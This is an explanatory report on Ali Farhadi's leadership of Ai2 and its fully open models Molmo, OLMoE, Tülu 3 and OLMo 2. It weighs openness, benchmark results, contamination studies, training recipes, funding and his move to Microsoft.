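# Ali Farhadi and Ai2's open models: Molmo, OLMoE, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

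## What did Ali Farhadi claim for fully open models?

Ali Farhadi, a computer vision researcher, led the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) from July 2023 to March 2026. During those years he argued that AI models should be fully open and that open models could compete with closed ones. Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle with a staff of about 200. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, and his fortune remains its main source of funding. It builds language models and related systems and releases them for free, often with the data and code used to make them.

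Farhadi became a professor at the University of Washington in 2012 and joined Ai2 in 2015 to lead its computer vision team, according to his official Ai2 biography, *Ali Farhadi*. While at Ai2, he co-founded Xnor.ai, a startup that ran deep-learning models directly on users' devices. Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and Farhadi led machine-learning work at Apple until he returned to Ai2 as chief executive. When he took the job, he called for research whose "data, algorithms, and models are open and available to all" in a statement published by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Ai2 released 111 models in 2024, his first full year in charge, according to GeekWire (2025).

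### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People usually call the finished parameters "weights" and put the count in the model's name. OLMo 2 13B, for example, has about 13 billion.

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of mostly web text, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters after every batch to improve the predictions. Many developers then add a short mid-training stage on better or more specialised text, such as academic papers and mathematics problems. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers,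 then reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. They save snapshots of the parameters, called checkpoints, throughout training.

The cost of training grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) required is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, that is about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the cost.

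To compare models, developers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and often report the average score over several. The average depends on which benchmarks the developer picked. It can also be misleading, though less visibly, if the training data includes the questions or something close to them.

### What counts as open

A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, is available only through its owner's service. Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model, but its developer withholds the training data and usually the full recipe. Meta's Llama models are the best-known example. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and recipe, so outsiders can study, change or repeat every stage of its development.

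Farhadi did not consider open-weight models open source. He told the Associated Press in February 2025 that they were "great", because people could take the weights and build on them, but that open source meant "access to every part of the puzzle". A few months earlier, in an interview for The Letter Two's *Ai2 Unveils OLMo 2, Calling It The Most Advanced Fully Open Language Model Yet* (2024), he had said that he should be able to understand someone's work well enough to change it for his own purposes. In his view, that could mean altering something early in the process, branching off in the middle, or just taking the end product with a right to use it.

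Under Farhadi's test, a researcher who wants to alter an early stage needs the training data and code, and one who wants to branch off in the middle needs a checkpoint from that point. Finished weights with a suitable licence meet only the requirement for a usable end product. GeekWire noted that when OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, it described their architecture in some detail but said only that the training data had a "focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Ai2's OLMo language models, welcomed the release but said it fell short of meaningful openness because it disclosed so little about the training data.

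Farhadi gave the Associated Press two guesses about why companies withhold their data. Some of it may be "a little bit" questionable, and companies may also see it as their most valuable asset, because collecting and refining it is slow, expensive work that strongly affects how a model behaves. He agreed that the data is that valuable.

Open training data made it possible to study Olmo 3, a later fully open model family from Ai2, for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data for examples that pose the same task as a benchmark question in different words. One question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data include a function that does the same job but is written differently, so a filter that searches for matching text will miss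 it.

The authors searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, for passages similar in meaning to each benchmark question. They found these by comparing numerical vectors that represent the meaning of the text, then had another language model judge whether each passage posed the same task as the question. Every MBPP problem had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. Their reproduction of Ai2's own filter removed fewer than 6% of the CodeForces duplicates and almost none of the MBPP ones. In the data for the last stage of post-training, they also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles on which Ai2 reports scores. Ai2 has since corrected that error.

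They then measured how such duplicates affect a score. They trained the Olmo 3 7B base model further on 10,000 ordinary examples, and in a parallel run replaced 500 of those with reworded versions of questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Each question in that half had four duplicates, a rate they had estimated from Olmo's real data. On the other half of MuSR, whose questions appeared in neither run, the second model scored 11.4 percentage points higher. Part of that gap came from a decline in the clean run, and the two models were level at the halfway mark, so the Olmo result is less reliable than the gap suggests. But two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points in the same experiment.

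The Qwen runs mark the boundary between the two kinds of openness rather neatly. Weights were enough to run the training experiment. They were no help in finding out whether Qwen had already met the benchmark questions, because nobody outside Alibaba can search its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues warned readers against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since that would penalise the one developer that had let them look. (Checkpoints permit a further kind of study, of when in training a skill or fault first appears, but this work started from finished models.)

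### Innovation, safety and performance

Farhadi claimed that openness speeds innovation, makes AI safer and more trustworthy, and need not reduce performance much. These claims are easy to conflate, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

Farhadi told the Associated Press that "the biggest threat to AI innovation is the closed nature of the practice." He based this on open-source software, where people build on each other's work because they can take it apart. He applied the argument particularly to science, saying that a researcher searching for a gene or cell structure can get only so far by downloading a model trained on web text and adjusting it. Ai2 hoped to enable scientists to train their own models. He also told GeekWire's *'Open source will win'* podcast that openness was the only way for the United States to keep its edge.

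There is decent evidence that openness helps people study models. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) cites the contamination study and outside work on demographic bias in clinical uses, the accuracy of models' stated knowledge cutoffs, and how models reason about drug names. The evidence that openness speeds up the building of better models is weaker. Nathan Lambert, who organised much of Ai2's post-training work, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, when he left in 2026, that graduate students at a leading university were building on Olmo. But Lambert, though a committed supporter of open models, granted in the same essay that the frontier (the most capable models of the day) dictates AI's immediate future, and judged that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been.

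Farhadi made the safety argument for fully open models at a New York conference in June 2024, which Axios covered in *Allen Institute CEO*. He said the industry had broken the public's trust by deploying AI "prematurely at scale". To win it back, developers would have to understand how their models produce a given output, and researchers would need the training data to work that out. He added that a wider community would find and fix faults that a few companies working alone would not. A year later, according to Ai2 (2025), he told the EmTech AI conference that transparency should be the default at every stage, including in how developers govern their systems.

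The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. The owner of a closed model can refuse a request, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the owner loses all of those controls, and a user with modest skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Some supporters of open models share this worry. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had championed open weights since 2023, signalled in 2025 that Meta might hold back future models for safety reasons, according to GeekWire.

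Farhadi replied by asking whether, if the technology is widely distributed and a threat appears, we would rather have "only a handful of people" able to fix it or "millions of experts". The ZebraLogic episode supports him slightly, since outsiders found a mistake that Ai2's staff had missed, and Ai2 fixed it. But his question assumes that the technology has already spread. He has a strong case if dangerous capabilities are going to get out anyway, because what matters then is how many people can respond. If they would otherwise have stayed behind a company's service, the release creates the exposure. A repair is also of limited use against someone who wants to exploit the flaw, because that person can keep the old copy. His argument is therefore stronger for accidents and hidden defects than for deliberate misuse.

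The strength of the objection depends on how capable the released model is. A model well behind the frontier gives a malicious user little that he could not get elsewhere. The claim about performance is therefore in tension with the claim about safety, because releasing open models becomes riskier as they approach the best closed ones.

### The releases behind the performance claim

Farhadi and his colleagues based their performance claim on four families of models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its sub-networks for each token and so needs less computation than its size suggests. Molmo, which Farhadi compared directly with the closed systems of the time, is a family of vision-language models that take images and text and answer in text. Tülu 3 is a post-training recipe and the models made with it, and OLMo 2 is a family of general language models.

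| Date | Release | Starting model | What Ai2 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OLMoE | None; Ai2 trained it from scratch | Weights, training data, code and training logs |
| September 2024 | Molmo, in several sizes up to 72B | Alibaba's Qwen2 72B for the largest; Qwen2 7B or Ai2's own language models for the others | Weights at first; Ai2's image-and-text data and training code later in 2024 |
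| November 2024 | Tülu 3 8B and 70B | Meta's Llama 3.1 base models | Weights, post-training data, code and recipe |
| November 2024 | OLMo 2 7B and 13B | None; Ai2 trained them from scratch | Weights, data, code, recipes and intermediate checkpoints |
| January 2025 | Tülu 3 405B | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model | Weights, post-training data, code and recipe |
| March 2025 | OLMo 2 32B | None; Ai2 trained it from scratch | Weights, data, code, recipes and intermediate checkpoints |

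Only OLMoE and OLMo 2 fully meet Farhadi's own test. The largest Molmo is built on an Alibaba model and every Tülu 3 model on a Meta model, and neither company published its pretraining data. An outsider can therefore redo Ai2's part of the work but not the pretraining, which is the most expensive part. This matters for the performance claim because these include the biggest models in the table, and a high score for Tülu 3 405B partly reflects Meta's work.

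Assessments of the models' performance differ sharply. The Associated Press wrote in the introduction to its interview with Farhadi that Tülu 3 405B "rivals OpenAI and China's DeepSeek on several benchmarks". Lambert's farewell essay described the Olmo models in retrospect as "obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even among models of similar size. Both could be right, since they describe different models, and only Tülu 3 405B was built on another developer's model.

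### Money and Farhadi's departure

Ai2's largest announced grant came in August 2025. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia another $77 million to an Ai2-led project to build fully open models for American scientists. The total of $152 million over five years is about $30 million a year. Farhadi said in the announcement that fully open AI was "not just a preference — it's a necessity". Ai2 reported that the project's computing system, near Austin, Texas, came into use in May 2026.

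On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that Farhadi was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs its board, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had discussed the change for about six months and that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said, and the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money. He added that Ai2 would continue to develop OLMo, that its 2026 programmes were fully funded, and that the departure did not affect the NSF and Nvidia project.

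Later that month GeekWire reported that Farhadi was joining Microsoft's AI organisation, which was building up a Superintelligence team to develop its own frontier models. Hajishirzi was going too, as were Ranjay Krishna, who had led Molmo, and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer. Farhadi wrote that he wanted to explore what becomes possible when AI is "built from within a frontier ecosystem".

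In the same article, unnamed sources said that Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing its general annual support with money for specific proposals. They said the fund, a $3.1 billion foundation that originated in Allen's instructions, would probably favour practical applications over open foundation models. GeekWire thought the change in funding helped to explain the departures. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategies. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2 who had become interim chief executive, said the institute remained committed to its mission and had the staff to carry the NSF and Nvidia project forward.

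By August 2026 Farhadi headed the Superintelligence team. He still called himself "a big advocate of open source" in GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), though Microsoft had not opened its frontier models and seemed to have no near-term plan to do so. A profile from about September by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, still listed Clark as interim chief executive, and Ai2 had announced no permanent successor in its news items up to November. That month Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change, Bishop reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (2026).

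## Did Molmo put open models on a par with GPT-4o?

On 25 September 2024, the day Ai2 released Molmo, MIT Technology Review reported Farhadi's strongest claim, that Molmo showed open development of AI to be on a par with closed. He was more careful at the launch event in Seattle, where he said he disliked the benchmark "game" and did not know whether Molmo was really better than its closed rivals. He concluded only that it was "playing the same game". According to GeekWire, he thought the benchmarks had scientific flaws but showed them anyway because the industry uses them widely. "Open and closed are getting very, very close together," he said.

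The largest Molmo was about level with GPT-4o on Ai2's own tests, but well behind most versions of GPT-4o on an independent ranking. It also got much of its ability from a language model that Alibaba had trained.

### From image to answer

*Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly standard design. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a connector converts those numbers into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

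The encoder accepts only square images of 336 by 336 pixels. Molmo's software therefore makes one shrunken copy of the whole image and also cuts the image into as many as 12 square crops. Neighbouring crops overlap by 56 pixels, so a detail near a border, such as the brand name on a bicycle, appears whole in at least one of them. The encoder divides each crop into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers describing each patch. The connector merges every block of four patches into one "visual token", in the same numerical form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual tokens and the user's question, and generates its reply one token at a time.

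Ai2 combined a separately pretrained encoder and language model, then trained them together in two stages. In the first, the model learned to describe images in detail. In the second, it learned a mixture of tasks, including answering questions, reading charts and documents, telling the time and pointing at things. Many developers begin with an extra stage that trains only the connector, on noisy image-and-text pairs from the web. Deitke and colleagues tried this with about 51 million pairs, found no gain in the average benchmark score, and left the stage out.

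### Captions that people spoke aloud

The first stage relies on PixMo-Cap, the largest human-made part of Ai2's PixMo data. It has 712,000 images with captions that average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, an older and widely used collection.

Ai2 had annotators describe images aloud because people asked to type long captions tend to mention a few prominent objects and stop. Typing is also slow, and an annotator can paste in text from a closed vision-language model, in which case Molmo would partly be learning to copy that model. Annotators had to speak for at least 60 seconds, later raised to 90, and answer seven questions, such as what objects were present and how many, what text appeared, and what was in the background. The recording was also evidence that a person had made the description. Speech-recognition software transcribed it, and a text-only language model turned the transcript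 into a caption, combining transcripts when several people had described the same image.

To test how much the spoken human captions helped, Deitke and colleagues had GPT-4o caption the same images and trained a 7B Molmo on the result. This model averaged 77.5 on their benchmarks, against 76.9 for the version trained on human captions, and human judges preferred it in 55% of comparisons, excluding ties. The human captions therefore worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's, which matters if the aim is to learn how to build such a model without a closed one to copy.

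Ai2 used closed models elsewhere in PixMo. To make 255,000 synthetic charts, tables and other documents, it used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the code that draws them and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to help produce the questions and answers. Both models processed only text and code. This is consistent with Ai2's statement that it used no outside vision-language model to interpret pictures, but that statement could make the data sound more independent of closed developers than it is.

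### Counting by pointing

PixMo also contains 2.3 million questions that annotators answered by clicking on the image. They marked every instance of an object, and Ai2 added cases where the object was absent. Molmo learned to point to objects by writing their locations as text coordinates, from 0 to 100 across and down the image.

Suppose a photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 800 pixels high shows three dogs, and someone asks Molmo how many there are. Molmo marks each dog with a numbered point, giving its position as a percentage of the photograph's width and height. A dog 620 pixels from the left edge and 200 from the top becomes point 1 (x = 62.0, y = 25.0). The other two are both 480 pixels from the top, at 150 and 800 pixels from the left, so they become point 2 (15.0, 60.0) and point 3 (80.0, 60.0), because the model works from top to bottom and then left to right. The number of the last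 point is the count. The user sees the three points as dots on the photograph and can check whether Molmo mistook a cat for a dog.

Pointing before counting makes the count more accurate. On validation questions from PixMo-Count, a test that Ai2 built, a model that pointed first and then counted got 86.3% right, compared with 80.2% for one that gave only a number and 77.6% for one that gave the number before the points. A model trained with the correct number of points in random places scored 76.3%, so the benefit does not come merely from writing a longer answer.

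### The benchmark lead over GPT-4o

Ai2 described the results differently at different times. In its launch press release, *Introducing Molmo*, Ai2 wrote that the 72B model "compares favorably" with Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4V, OpenAI's earlier vision model. In its October newsletter, Ai2 wrote that Molmo outperformed GPT-4o across 11 benchmarks. In the December abstract, Deitke and colleagues ranked Molmo-72B "second only to GPT-4o" on both the benchmarks and a human evaluation.

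New results do not explain the change. Molmo-72B averages 81.2 in the tables of both the September and December versions, and GPT-4o averages 78.5 in the December one. The body of the December version still gives Molmo-72B the highest benchmark score and second place in human preference. The abstract is wrong about the benchmarks, and the error remained when the computer vision conference CVPR published *Molmo and PixMo* in 2025.

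Molmo-72B's 2.7-point lead over GPT-4o, however, comes entirely from counting, a skill that Ai2 had specially trained. Two of the 11 benchmarks test counting, and one of those is PixMo-Count. Molmo-72B averaged 88.2 on the two, and GPT-4o about 74. On the other nine, which cover documents, diagrams, everyday photographs and mathematics, both models averaged 79.6.

Ai2 also trained Molmo on the practice portions of six of those nine benchmarks and taught it the style of answer each one expects. This is common and legitimate, and closed developers may well do the same without saying so, but it makes small differences in scores hard to interpret. Deitke and colleagues warned that it can significantly affect scores. The way images are presented can also affect them. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, Molmo-72B scored 86.4 when the labels sat in opaque boxes and 96.3, the figure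 used in the main table, when the boxes were transparent.

One Molmo experiment supports Farhadi's distrust of benchmarks rather well. The team fine-tuned a 7B Molmo on academic datasets alone, without PixMo in the second stage. Its benchmark average was 72.5, only slightly below the standard version's 76.9. But when people compared the two models' answers, they preferred those of the academic-only model in just 17% of the comparisons that had a winner.

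### What people preferred

For the main human evaluation, Ai2 collected about 15,000 image-question pairs in ten categories. In each comparison, an annotator saw an image, a question and answers from two unnamed models, then chose the better answer or declared a tie. About 870 annotators made more than 325,000 comparisons among 27 models.

Ai2 turned these choices into Elo ratings by fitting a Bradley-Terry model. This gives each AI model a rating R such that the chance of people preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). Two models with equal ratings are equally likely to be preferred, and a model with a 100-point lead is preferred about 64% of the time. GPT-4o came first, with Molmo-72B just behind it.

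But the questions suited Molmo. Counting and image description, two of its strengths, made up about a fifth of them, and Ai2 recruited the question writers from the workers who annotated its training data. Chatbot Arena, an independent site that ranks models by users' votes, placed Molmo-72B much lower. In its English-language vision ranking of 13 November 2024, Molmo-72B had 1115 points and was behind 13 closed models. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o had 1213, a gap at which voters would prefer GPT-4o nearly two times in three. The August version had only 1131, and its lead over Molmo-72B was within the margin of error. Deitke and colleagues reported this ranking and attributed the difference to the types of question. Molmo-72B led the open-weight models in the ranking, but was only two points ahead of Alibaba's own vision model, Qwen2-VL-72B.

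Some results are far from parity, in both directions. Molmo-72B read the time correctly from 65.6% of clocks in photographs and film stills, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4o, because Ai2 had trained Molmo on 826,000 computer-drawn clock faces. But training on images also damaged the language model, including its mathematics, which would have mattered more than clock reading to someone choosing a general assistant in 2024. The 7B version built on Qwen2 fell from 40.3 to 11.5 on MATH, a text-only test of competition mathematics, and mixing in a tenth of the Tülu 3 post-training data brought it back only to 27.5.

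### What Molmo borrowed

Ai2 built four versions of Molmo from different language models, using the same image data and nearly the same recipe, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the starting model contributed. The MMMU benchmark contains college-level questions with figures, and MathVista contains math problems with images.

| Version | Starting language model | Average of 11 | MMMU | MathVista | PixMo-Count |
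|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoE-1B | Ai2's OLMoE (fully open) | 68.6 | 34.9 | 34.0 | 79.6 |
| Molmo-7B-O | Ai2's OLMo 7B (fully open) | 74.6 | 39.3 | 44.5 | 83.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | Alibaba's Qwen2 7B (open-weight) | 77.3 | 45.3 | 51.6 | 84.8 |
| Molmo-72B | Alibaba's Qwen2 72B (open-weight) | 81.2 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 85.2 |

The two 7B versions make the cleanest comparison. Replacing OLMo with Qwen2 adds 1.5 points on counting, but 6.0 on MMMU and 7.1 on MathVista. Ai2's data seems to have taught all the models to see and count, while their ability to reason about images depended much more on the language model. The best version with an Ai2 language model did well for its size, averaging 3.9 points less than GPT-4o.

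Even that version was not fully open. All four models use CLIP, an image encoder whose weights OpenAI released without the training data. Deitke and colleagues later tried MetaCLIP, Meta's encoder with open data, in the 7B model built on Qwen2, and it worked about as well. They wrote that they should have used it throughout, but they had tested it too late to retrain everything. They promised another Molmo that would combine MetaCLIP with OLMo, so that all its training data would be public. Based on their experiment, that model would probably perform nearly as well as Molmo-7B-O, but the result gives no reason to expect a fully open model to match Molmo-72B.

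On launch day, VentureBeat quoted Ai2's best-known claim about Molmo, from a post on X, that it used "1000x less data" than its proprietary rivals. Ani Kembhavi, a senior research director at Ai2, said in the press release that developers typically train such models on billions of images, whereas Ai2 used better data on a scale 1,000 times smaller. The release put the number at slightly under a million images. That number leaves out the data used to train the borrowed parts, both the web-scale collection of images and text for CLIP and all the text on which Alibaba pretrained Qwen2. It also undercounts the images Ai2 itself used, since the datasets in the second training stage add up to about 3.2 million images, including the drawn clocks and some repeats.

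The claim is reasonable if it is about how much computing it takes to add vision to an existing language model. Training Molmo-72B from existing components took about 12,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, or less than three days on the clusters Ai2 used. A university group that could not pretrain a 72B language model might manage this amount of training.

### Molmo 2 and Molmo 3

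Ai2 released Molmo 2 in December 2025, while Farhadi was still chief executive, and extended the method to video. The model samples two frames per second, up to a limit, and attaches a time to each point, so it can show when and where something happens or follow an object through a clip. The 4B and 8B versions are built on Alibaba's Qwen3, and a 7B version, Molmo2-O, is built on OLMo. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the closed models of late 2025. The preference ratings come from about 105,000 human comparisons, and the pointing score (F1) combines the share of the model's points that were right with the share of the objects it found.

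| Model | Average on video benchmarks | Human preference (Elo) | Video pointing (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 1096 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.6 | 1031 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.0 | 1082 | 20.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 63.1 | 1057 | 38.4 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 59.7 | 1033 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.6 | 1008 | 3.5 |

This time, Molmo2-8B trailed GPT-5 by 7.5 points on the general benchmarks and by 12 on long videos. Clark and colleagues attributed the long-video gap to limited computing power and a lack of open training data for long videos. People still slightly preferred Molmo2-8B's answers to GPT-5's. The OLMo version probably matters more to Farhadi's argument, because people rated its answers level with GPT-5's and it beat every closed model at pointing.

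The pointing scores warrant some caution because Ai2 built the test, which has only 181 examples, from the same kind of annotations as its training data. Clark and colleagues also tried several ways of prompting the closed models and found none that worked well, so those models' low scores partly reflect an unfamiliar task. In object tracking, Molmo2-8B scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on every test set, including established benchmarks.

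Pointing has since proved useful for controlling a web browser, as Ai2 had hoped in 2024. In April 2026 Ai2 introduced MolmoWeb, an agent built on Molmo 2 that looks at a screenshot and decides what to do next. Ai2 reported the best results of any open-weight agent on four benchmarks, and better results than some agents built on proprietary models. Ai2's *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* describes a later version trained by reinforcement learning.

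Molmo 3 came out on 3 December 2026, almost nine months after Ai2 announced Farhadi's departure. Wiggers's *Molmo 3* (2026) presented it as a model that understands three-dimensional scenes while keeping Molmo 2's general abilities. It can estimate how far away a point is, tell which way a surface faces, and find the same spot from another viewpoint. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026) that the 8B version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra on 11 of the 13 abilities for which Ai2 published scores. As with counting in 2024, Ai2 chose the abilities and had trained the model specifically for several of them. Ai2 released the weights immediately under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but had not posted the training code a day later.

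## Did Tülu 3 close the gap in post-training?

When training on images damaged Molmo's mathematics, Ai2 had run into a common problem in post-training, where teaching a model one skill can make it worse at others. Tülu 3, which Ai2 released on 21 November 2024, is a recipe for managing that problem and a family of models made with it. (A tülu is a cross between two kinds of camel.)

On the tests Ai2 used during development, the 70B model did about as well as the smaller models OpenAI and Anthropic were selling at the time. A 405B version, released in January 2025, roughly matched GPT-4o. But on tests Ai2 had set aside during development, the 8B and 70B models did worse than Meta's assistants, which start from the same base models. Tülu 3 narrowed the gap and made post-training much easier to study, but the evidence that it closed the gap is weak.

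### Why companies guarded post-training

Sophie Lebrecht, then Ai2's chief operating officer, said in The Letter Two's *Ai2 Releases Tulu 3 to Unlock the Open-Source Post-Training Black Box* (2024) that companies kept post-training "under lock and key" because it makes models "usable and sellable". *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data the day before the release.

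Nathan Lambert recalled in his launch post, *Tülu 3*, that open developers also could not afford a good human preference dataset, which cost $100,000 to $1 million. A cheaper method helped them catch up in late 2023, but a year later many still relied on one preference dataset of about 60,000 examples. Meta, by comparison, had about 200 people working on post-training.

Hanna Hajishirzi told The Letter Two that her team had started training a model to answer complex science questions, and that it made things up when they asked it who Barack Obama was. This happened because all of a model's skills share the same parameters, so an adjustment that improves its science answers can also change its other answers. Developers therefore have to mix training data for many skills and keep testing all of them.

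### Prompts, examples and comparisons

Ai2 began by collecting prompts, the questions and instructions that a model learns to answer. Some came from public datasets, including real conversations with chatbots. To fill gaps in mathematics, coding and instruction following, the team had GPT-4o write new problems. To vary them, the team had it write from the viewpoints of about 250,000 invented people, such as a machine-learning researcher.

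They then searched the prompts for test questions. They counted a test question as matched if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token sequences it shared with one training prompt. If a dataset matched more than 2% of any benchmark's questions, they removed either the whole dataset or the matching prompts. One mathematics dataset lost 11.3% of its contents this way. Lambert and colleagues also tried searching by meaning, but could not reliably tell a reworded test question from a different question on a similar topic. Their filter could therefore miss reworded duplicates like those Spiesberger and colleagues later found in Olmo 3's data.

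The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to about 939,000 prompts. People wrote some of the answers, and GPT-4o and other models wrote many of the rest. To choose the mix of training data, the team trained specialised models to see how high each score could go, then combined the datasets and adjusted the proportions. Leaving out the mathematics data cut the 8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 76.2 to 64.1. Leaving out the safety data reduced its safety score by 18 points and barely changed most of its other scores.

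In the second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, Ai2 collected four answers from different models, often including Tülu itself, and had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The top-rated answer became the "chosen" one, and a random lower-rated answer the "rejected" one. The training program measures how much each answer's log probability has risen since the stage began, divides that by the answer's length, and adjusts the model to raise the chosen answer's result above the rejected one's. Dividing by length matters because human and AI judges tend to favour long answers.

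The 8B model learned from about 271,000 such pairs and the 70B from 334,000. The older alternative is to train a separate reward model to predict preferences, then use reinforcement learning to maximise its scores. In Ai2's comparison, this approach took about 28 hours on two machines and scored slightly lower than DPO, which took four hours on one.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the last stage, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Training aims to maximise

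E[ v(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ], where v(x, y) = 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer the model generates. π_θ is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and θ is its parameters. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. E means the average over prompts and generated answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy. It is the average of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers from π_θ, and equals zero if the two models are identical. β sets how heavily drift is penalized, and was 0.05 for the final 8B model.

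Suppose a teacher buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives one pencil to each of 30 pupils. How many are left? The correct answer is 4 × 12 − 30 = 18. The program compares the last number in the model's reply with 18, so a reply ending in 18 earns 10 and one ending in 42 earns nothing. If the starting model is right six times in ten, its average is 6, with no penalty. If after some training it is right eight times in ten and its KL is 4, the objective is 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 4 = 7.8. A version that was right nine times in ten but had drifted to a KL of 60 would score 9 − 3 = 6, the same as the starting model.

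The penalty helps keep the model from losing its other abilities as it learns to do well on the checked problems. When the team weakened the penalty, the model usually drifted further and its average score across all the tests fell. The check is crude, because faulty reasoning that happens to end in 18 earns the full reward.

Ai2 used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the other half included instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that others had already rewarded models for correct answers in mathematics. They extended the method to instruction following, made it a stage in training a general assistant, and gave it the name now commonly used for it.

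### What each stage added

Ai2 developed the recipe using 12 scores covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety. The averages after each stage are below. The 405B averages cover nine scores and leave out safety.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
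| Tülu 3 405B | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |

DPO contributed much more to these averages than RLVR, the part that later became famous. More than half of the 70B model's gain from DPO came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. DPO used GPT-4o's preferences as training data, which ought to help the model on a test scored by an AI judge.

RLVR had a narrower effect. It raised the 8B model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and its MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7. The 405B model gained 7.4 points on MATH, though about half of that recovered what it had lost during DPO. Some forgetting remained in the finished recipe, as the 70B model's safety score fell from 94.4 after supervised fine-tuning to 88.3 at the end.

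A team that checks its models against the same tests for months may end up with a recipe that works well on little else. Ai2 guarded against this by choosing seven other tests and not looking at its models' scores on them until development was over. Meta's Instruct models are the natural comparison because Meta post-trained them from the same base models.

| Average | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
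|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development tests | 65.1 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| Unseen tests | 34.2 | 36.4 | 47.2 | 51.3 |

Lambert wrote in *Tülu 3* that the team set out to surpass Meta's post-trained models and succeeded. That is true on the development tests, but Meta's models scored higher on the unseen ones. Lambert and colleagues cautioned that Meta may have used some of the unseen tests in its own development, which would inflate Llama's scores. They also found that Tülu had learned to write mathematics in the typesetting format that MATH requires, which interfered with both its reasoning and the marking of its answers on another mathematics test.

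The instruction-following results are harder to excuse. Ai2 had made training data using the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, and the 70B model satisfied 83.2% of that benchmark's prompts. On a new test of the same design with different constraints, it satisfied 27.8%. Llama's score fell almost as much, from 88.0% to 34.5%, so overfitting to IFEval was not unique to Ai2.

### Against the smaller closed models

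In November 2024 Ai2 compared Tülu 3 with three closed models, using only the development tests.

| Model | Average of 12 |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 76.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.7 |

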